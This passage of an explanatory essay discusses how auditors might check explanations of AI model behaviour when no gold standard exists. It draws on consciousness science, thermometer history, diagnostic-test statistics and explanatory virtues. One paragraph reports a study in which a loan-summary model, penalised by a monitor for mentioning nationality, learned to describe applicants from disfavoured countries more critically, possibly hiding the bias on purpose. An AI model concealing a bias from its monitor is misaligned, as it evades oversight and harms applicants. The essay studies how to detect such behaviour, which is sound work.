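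Im and colleagues looked for where the suggestion took effect by keeping the text of a response fixed and comparing the model's next-token predictions with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to alter the activations so that the model's predictions under one prompt resembled those under the other. The most influential alterations were often at the words of the question and at tokens with little meaning, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation.

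The small network was only a source of hypotheses, because it might produce the same predictions in a different way from the original models. For DeepSeek, it also reproduced less than half of the suggestion's effect. The researchers therefore tested the original models with activation patching. In the run with the suggestion, they replaced the activations at the question and filler tokens with those from the run without it. This moved the predictions a substantial part of the way towards what the model would have written without the suggestion. In one of Gemma's responses, for example, the model became more likely to describe the author as feeling guilt and less likely to describe suspicion.

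The loan auditor could use the same method to find where in the model a postcode takes effect, but would need different edits to find what the postcode stands for. The model may associate it with low incomes, an ethnic group or past defaults, and all three explanations predict that changing the postcode will change the decision. The auditor could compare postcodes with similar incomes and default rates but different ethnic makeup. If the rejection rates still differed, neither income nor past defaults would be enough to explain the effect.

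## Combining fallible checks when there is no gold standard

An auditor can test whether a bank's model relies on postcodes by changing them and counting the decisions that change, but some claims about a model can't be tested this way. The bank might say that its model rejected an applicant because it believed she would default. Nobody planted that belief, and nobody knows how to remove it without changing anything else. The auditor may still have weaker evidence, such as the model's self-report, a description of its activations and a judge model's verdict. All of these can be wrong, and there is no gold standard, or check of known accuracy, to show how often.

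Scientists who study consciousness have long had this problem, because much of their evidence is what people say about their own experience.

### Can anyone check an introspective report?

In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen. The participant says whether it was a square or a diamond, and then whether they saw it or guessed. The researchers know which shape they showed, so they can mark the first answer. They cannot mark the second answer this way, because it is an introspective report and nobody else can observe the participant's experience.

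Researchers could try to validate reports of seeing by checking them against a brain signal or behaviour that usually accompanies them. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, quotes an objection Alvin Goldman made in 2002. The signal or behaviour can validate the reports only if it accurately measures consciousness, and Goldman asked how anyone could establish that without relying on reports. This is a version of the problem of the criterion. Like Alston, Goldman did not conclude that people should stop trusting the reports.

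Elizabeth Irvine is more pessimistic. She argues that researchers trust introspective reports when they match other evidence and ignore them when they don't, so the reports never settle a dispute. Learning how people produce the reports might help, but she expects this to involve many factors that vary across tasks and people. *Calibrating Introspection* takes a middle position, holding that people do learn about their own minds by introspection, but that it is surprisingly hard to make a principled case for trusting introspection only in part.

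Michel replies that an inaccurate measure can still correct another one. He starts from two principles, both with exceptions: the better someone can pick out information about an object, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. If a large picture of a squirrel stays on the screen for three seconds, performance and reports should agree, so a way of collecting reports that produced a mismatch would be suspect.

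The principles conflict in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing objects but can identify them better than chance. Michel thinks the second principle gives researchers some reason to side with the reports. In other cases, researchers can use performance to correct the reports. For example, people who are unsure whether they saw a faint object tend to say that they did not, and researchers can detect this bias because the standard measure of performance is protected against it. Michel claims that such mutual correction is possible, not that consciousness science has already achieved it.

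### How thermometers came to correct sensation

Michel's main example comes from Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Researchers came to trust the first instruments, called thermoscopes, because these agreed with sensations of hot and cold. Yet researchers later trusted the instruments more than the sensations, with good reason.

If someone moves one hand from warm water and the other from cold water into a bucket of lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. It can't be both if a thing is never in several incompatible states at once, an assumption Michel calls the principle of single value. Thermoscopes did not give conflicting results like these, so they were as good as sensation where sensation seemed trustworthy, and better where it contradicted itself. Later researchers compared thermometers with each other to test whether the readings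 varied with the liquid, gas or type of glass used.

Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks that two worries remain. One, the primacy worry, is that a measure derived from reports may be unable to overrule them. In the bucket example, the two hands' sensations conflict, so there is no consistent report for the thermometer to overrule. People with blindsight, however, consistently deny seeing anything. If scientists trust performance as a sign of consciousness only because the two go together in their own experience, it is unclear how performance could show that someone else's reports are wrong.

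The arbitrariness worry is that, even if performance can overrule reports, there may be no principled way to choose between them. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, siding with either would be arbitrary. The choice is easier in some cases, such as Anton syndrome. People with this condition have severe visual loss but deny it and invent details of the scene around them, and nobody thinks their reports deserve equal weight. Researchers disagree about which evidence to trust in blindsight, and Mckilliam suspects that they tend to choose the evidence that suits their preferred theory of consciousness.

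### Asking what best explains a mismatch

Mckilliam answers both worries with inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. He applies it twice, and illustrates it with a modified version of the bucket example. Someone puts a hand in a bucket of water that feels cold, then in another that feels considerably warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The sensations do not contradict each other, because two buckets can easily have different temperatures.

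The first inference is that thermometer readings and sensations probably have a common cause, temperature, because they match too often for coincidence. The second is that when they disagree, and nobody can find anything that would have made the thermometer inaccurate, the best explanation is that the sensation was wrong. This explanation would be stronger if someone could say why the sensation was wrong, for instance because the hand had just been in cold water. We can therefore use a measure to correct sensation even if we first trusted the measure because it agreed with sensation.

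Mckilliam then applies the method to mental imagery. People with aphantasia say that they have no mental pictures. For a long time, nobody could tell whether they were right or merely described their experience differently, but researchers have since found physical effects that accompany the reports:

- If each eye sees a different coloured grid, people see the grids alternately. Imagining the green grid beforehand usually makes people more likely to see it first, but this effect was almost absent in people with aphantasia.
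- Frightening stories raised the electrical conductance of their skin less than other people's, although frightening pictures affected both groups similarly.
- Their pupils responded to bright objects that they saw, but not to bright objects that they tried to imagine.

If someone reported vivid images but showed none of these effects, and nobody could find a fault in the experiments, Mckilliam would conclude that the report was probably mistaken. The reverse case is harder, because someone who denies having images but shows all three effects may be wrong or may have unconscious images. Mckilliam would look for further evidence that some people have only unconscious imagery. If a thorough search found none, he would again conclude that the report was wrong.

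This works only if unconscious imagery would leave some measurable difference, and Mckilliam assumes that experience is systematically related to thought and the brain. The evidence is also mixed. In one study, people who reported weak imagery still took longer to mentally rotate an object the further they had to turn it, a pattern researchers had long taken as a sign of imagery.

### Applying the method to language models

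In some ways, a language model is a better subject than a person. Researchers can rerun it from the same starting point, which psychologists cannot do with a human participant. They can also change one detail of the input, inspect the model's activations, and question one copy without affecting another copy's decision.

These advantages help with another kind of calibration Michel describes, in which scientists predict how an instrument would behave with and without a suspected source of error. Physicists used this method to correct atomic clocks for the effects of magnetic fields. The method is hard to apply to human introspection, which Eric Schwitzgebel called "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". With a language model, researchers can at least add a known concept to the activations and measure how the model's report changes, as Lindsey did.

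The principle of single value also holds for many claims about causes. For a given model, set of applications and edit, there is one true change in the rejection rate. If postcodes have no effect according to the bank model's self-report but a large effect according to the edits, the two cannot both be right. The primacy worry doesn't arise here, because nobody learned to trust the edits by comparing them with self-reports.

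However, the comparison with thermometers fails at its first inference, from agreement to a common cause. Sensations agreed closely with thermoscopes in ordinary cases, but the self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected matched measured behaviour poorly, so there was little agreement to explain. A model's self-reports would have to match its measured behaviour on many ordinary questions before they deserved much weight on questions that nobody can check by measurement.

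Claims about beliefs are even harder to check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that testing such a detector requires examples confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. The labels depend on what the model believed and intended, which the researchers consider difficult to establish and possibly underdetermined, meaning that the evidence may not single out an answer. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may therefore have been honest both times, so the principle of single value does not hold across conversations.

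In one of their examples, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding the bias from the monitor on purpose, or it may have just picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

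Smith and colleagues suggest varying the circumstances. Suppose a dog whines at the door when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and is not trying to make the owner believe anything. Similarly, an auditor could tell the loan model that nobody checks its summaries for nationality. If the model then began to mention nationality openly, that would be some evidence that it had been avoiding the monitor. The test would not measure belief, because there is no agreed scale for interpreting the result.

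### Why two checks are not enough

Medical researchers often have to evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing which patients are ill. They have developed statistical methods for estimating the tests' error rates from the results alone, and an auditor could apply the same methods to checks on explanations.

Let p be the share of explanations that are true. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that the first and second checks approve a true explanation, and b₁ and b₂ the probabilities that they approve a false one. If the checks make their errors independently, then:

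share approved by both = p × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − p) × b₁ × b₂

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses the same formula for two blood tests. The auditor can count four outcomes: both checks approve, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent, while the formula has five unknowns.

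In an invented example, two checks both approve 29% of the explanations, each approves another 21% alone, and both reject the remaining 29%. At least three very different situations would produce exactly these results:

| Share true | True explanations each check approves | False explanations each check approves | Chance that an explanation approved by both is true | Share both would approve in a second set |
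|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 40% | 56% | 42% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 84% | 39% |
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 99% | 36% |

More explanations of the same kind would make the 29% and 21% more precise, but would not show which row is right.

Treating one of the checks as perfect can bias the estimates for the others. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn of this bias when a senior clinician's diagnosis is assumed to be always accurate. For instance, a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are if a doctor's mistakes count as correct answers. Using experts' published explanations as an answer key carries the same risk.

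### Adding a third check or a second set

A third check makes the problem solvable in principle. Using R checks on one set of explanations gives 2R + 1 unknowns and 2ᴿ − 1 independent facts. Two checks give five unknowns and only three facts, while three give seven of each.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find the estimates for medical records. Applied to explanations, the method works as follows:

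1. Guess which explanations are true, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each check approves true and false explanations.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each explanation is true, which gives more weight to the checks that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Walter and Irwig applied this kind of model to the readings of three radiologists who had separately examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the workers had the condition.

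| Radiologist | Healthy workers called ill | Ill workers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% |

The figures in the last column are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The second radiologist appears to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that a tendency of the first and third to make the same mistakes would also explain the results.

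Two checks can be enough if the auditor has two sets of explanations with different shares of true ones. In the invented example, suppose each check approves 60% of a second set. The last column of the table gives the share that both checks would approve in each situation. The auditor can compare the observed share with these predictions to identify the right row, but the predictions differ by only three percentage points, and with 1,000 explanations the margin of error would be about three points either way.

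*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) introduced this method and applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This close agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the tests were positive in healthy people.

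The method also assumes that each check has the same error rates in both sets. This assumption could fail if an auditor used explanations based on experiments as one set and untested guesses as the other. False explanations in the first set might sound more scientific, and raters might then approve them more often than false guesses.

Even with the right assumptions, the equations have two solutions that fit the results equally well, one with the true and false explanations swapped. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the established test is better than chance. That is a modest assumption for a tuberculosis test, but whether raters can judge what caused a model's behaviour better than chance is part of what the auditor needs to find out.

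### When the checks share an error

All these calculations assume that, among true explanations and among false ones, a mistake by one check does not make a mistake by another more likely. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less convincing for the two skin tests they analyse.

Consider two raters who respond only to plausibility. Each approves 90% of plausible explanations and 10% of implausible ones. Plausible explanations make up 75% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. An auditor gives the raters 1,000 explanations from each of two sources. The first source's explanations are 20% true and the second's are 60% true. The auditor doesn't know any of these percentages, or that the raters respond only to plausibility.

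| Verdicts | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 450 | 530 |
| Only the first rater approves | 90 | 90 |
| Only the second rater approves | 90 | 90 |
| Neither approves | 370 | 290 |

The auditor applies Hui and Walter's method to these counts:

| | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| True explanations each rater approves | 90% | 70% |
| False explanations each rater approves | 10% | 50% |
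| Likelihood ratio of one approval | 9 | 1.4 |
| True explanations, first source | 55% | 20% |
| True explanations, second source | 65% | 60% |
| Chance that an explanation from the first source is true if both approve | 99% | 27% |

The estimates fit the counts perfectly, but they describe plausibility rather than truth. The raters' verdicts are independent once plausibility is fixed, so the calculation has sorted the explanations into plausible and implausible ones. The auditor only assumed that these groups were the true and false explanations. The reasoning is circular again, because the auditor is using the raters' agreement to certify their accuracy.

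Adding a better check can mislead the auditor further. Suppose the auditor adds an experiment that approves 95% of true explanations and 5% of false ones, however plausible they are, and applies the three-check method to the second source. The raters' estimated rates stay at 90% and 10%, but the experiment appears to approve 67% of true explanations and 44% of false ones, so the best check looks like the worst. Walter and Irwig warn that an observer can seem less skilled because the others share errors.

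Shared errors are common in medicine too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons: tests often work in similar ways, and severe cases may be easier for all of them to detect than mild ones. According to *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the usual estimates from three tests have no basis when conditional independence fails.

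With four or more checks, the auditor has more facts than unknowns and can test whether the model fits. But *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, reports problems with relying on such tests. In the invented example, even a perfect test of fit would detect no problem if all four raters responded only to plausibility.

Other models allow for shared errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes several that add terms for the dependence between tests, but these terms are further unknowns to estimate. The analyst also has to know which tests share errors, ideally from how the tests work. An auditor would therefore ask whether two judge models were trained on similar text, or whether the raters saw the model's self-report before giving their verdicts.

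Knowing the truth about a few cases helps far more than getting another opinion. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of work by Albert and Dodd, it is nearly impossible to tell from test results alone which pattern of shared errors is correct, although the estimates depend on it. If researchers know the truth for even a small percentage of cases, the estimates depend little on which pattern they assume. In the invented example, 50 explanations that experiments had already shown to be false would be enough to expose the problem, because each rater would approve about 25 of them, while the estimates predict 5.

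### Choosing between explanations by their virtues

Sometimes two explanations fit all the available evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with such a case, in which two research teams studying the same task proposed seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of one model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties they believe make an explanation more likely to be true.

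| Virtue | Definition | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data used to develop it | Choosing the data |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes new data | Choosing the new tests |
| Co-explanation, a form of unity | How much better it predicts the observations together than one at a time | Choosing which observations to combine |
| Simplicity | How few things it assumes, how short its description is, or how short a program could produce it | Choosing the measure and the language |
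| Being hard to vary | Whether every small change makes the balance of accuracy and simplicity worse | Choosing the measure of simplicity |

The auditor can check accuracy and fruitfulness against measured outcomes. Simplicity is harder to assess because different measures of it can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that finding the right measure for explanations of neural networks is still an open question.

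They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

In the loan example, the choice between two explanations can depend on how complexity is measured. The first explanation, that the model rejects applicants from certain postcodes, correctly predicts 160 of 200 decisions. The second adds an exception for applicants with high savings and correctly predicts 170. If each explanation assigns its predictions a probability equal to its success rate, the exception raises the first term of the score by about 22 bits. The exception is therefore worth adding if describing it takes 15 bits, but not if it takes 30. The number of bits depends on the description language, for example on whether it has a short term for "high savings".

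Background beliefs also affect the choice, because the framework includes each explanation's prior probability. Explanation A would have a higher prior than explanation B because people expect lenders to care about income. The same expectation misled the raters, so if the auditor also cited their approval as further support for A, the auditor would be counting one belief twice.

An explanation can have virtues such as simplicity and breadth and still be false. Claude said it adds numbers by carrying the 1. This account is simple and covers sums of any length, but tracing Claude's activations produced evidence against it.

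A method called compact proofs can make some of these virtues more objective by turning an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the model performs. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one makes the proof easier to check, so neither accuracy nor simplicity depends on whether a reader likes the explanation. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for much larger models.

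Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison of methods still relies on judgement. They rate how well four methods, including sparse autoencoders and compact proofs, account for each virtue, on a scale of well, moderately or poorly. They publish their criteria, so readers can dispute the ratings. But the ratings cannot show that the favoured methods produce true explanations more often. Showing that would require testing the methods on cases where researchers already know the answer, such as networks compiled from a program.
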